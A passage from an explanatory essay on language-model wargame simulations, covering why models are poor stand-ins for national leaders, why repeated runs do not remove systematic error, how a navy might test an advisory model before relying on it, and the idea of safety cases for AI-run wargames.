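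### What these simulations can be used for

Panda and Reddie argue that games played entirely by language models can't show how human leaders would fight a nuclear war. They would rather use the models to support games with human players, for instance by drafting scenarios, anticipating players' questions and finding patterns in hundreds of pages of notes. League and Dawson agree that games between models mainly reveal how models behave, but they expect people and AI to make future decisions together, which makes the models' behaviour worth studying.

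Wargames provide direct evidence that the models are poor stand-ins for leaders. The National Security Institute at George Mason University used AI to play Russia in a wargame about the Arctic. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the models still tended to behave highly rationally even after the designers added Russian priorities and institutional pressures. Such behaviour can fail to reflect a leader's psychology, the interests of the regime and sudden political changes. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation, which would be a serious weakness in a crisis without precedent.

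Running more games doesn't remove a systematic error. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise answer that is still wrong. To find the error, researchers need to compare the model with something outside it, such as the choices of human players. There is no real record of nuclear war to use for this comparison.

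The simulations are much better suited to testing a model before armed forces rely on its advice. Such a test measures the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't matter that the model imitates a president poorly. *WARBENCH (2026)*, another military benchmark, describes itself as this kind of safety check, not as a tool for operations.

Suppose A's navy wants to give duty officers a language model that suggests how to respond to incidents. The navy could describe the shot in the strait to the model and ask for advice thousands of times, varying whether the prompt includes an ultimatum and whether it is in B's language. It would record how often the model recommended an attack and how often it recommended telling B at once that a vessel had fired. The navy should also put the same questions to experienced officers, for the human comparison that the nuclear benchmark lacks. It should test the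 complete system, including the instructions and documents the officers would use, because Jensen and colleagues warn that these can change a model's behaviour.

Clean results would hold only for the situations the navy had tried, as with tests of the patrol vessel itself. They also wouldn't show what officers do with the model's advice. A tired officer may accept a bad suggestion because of automation bias, so the navy would need a separate exercise with people and the model working together.

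Glenn Matlin, who studies language models in wargames, wants a safety case for AI-run wargames. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use them for systems such as nuclear power plants, where the burden of proof is on the operator.

A wargame's organisers would first have to say which decision the results will inform. If the game only helps designers find gaps in a scenario before people play it, modest evidence may be enough because a mistake does little harm. But if a ministry wants to use 500 simulated games to predict whether B would back down after a warning shot, the organisers would have to show that the models back down in the same circumstances as B's leaders, which nobody has shown for any model.
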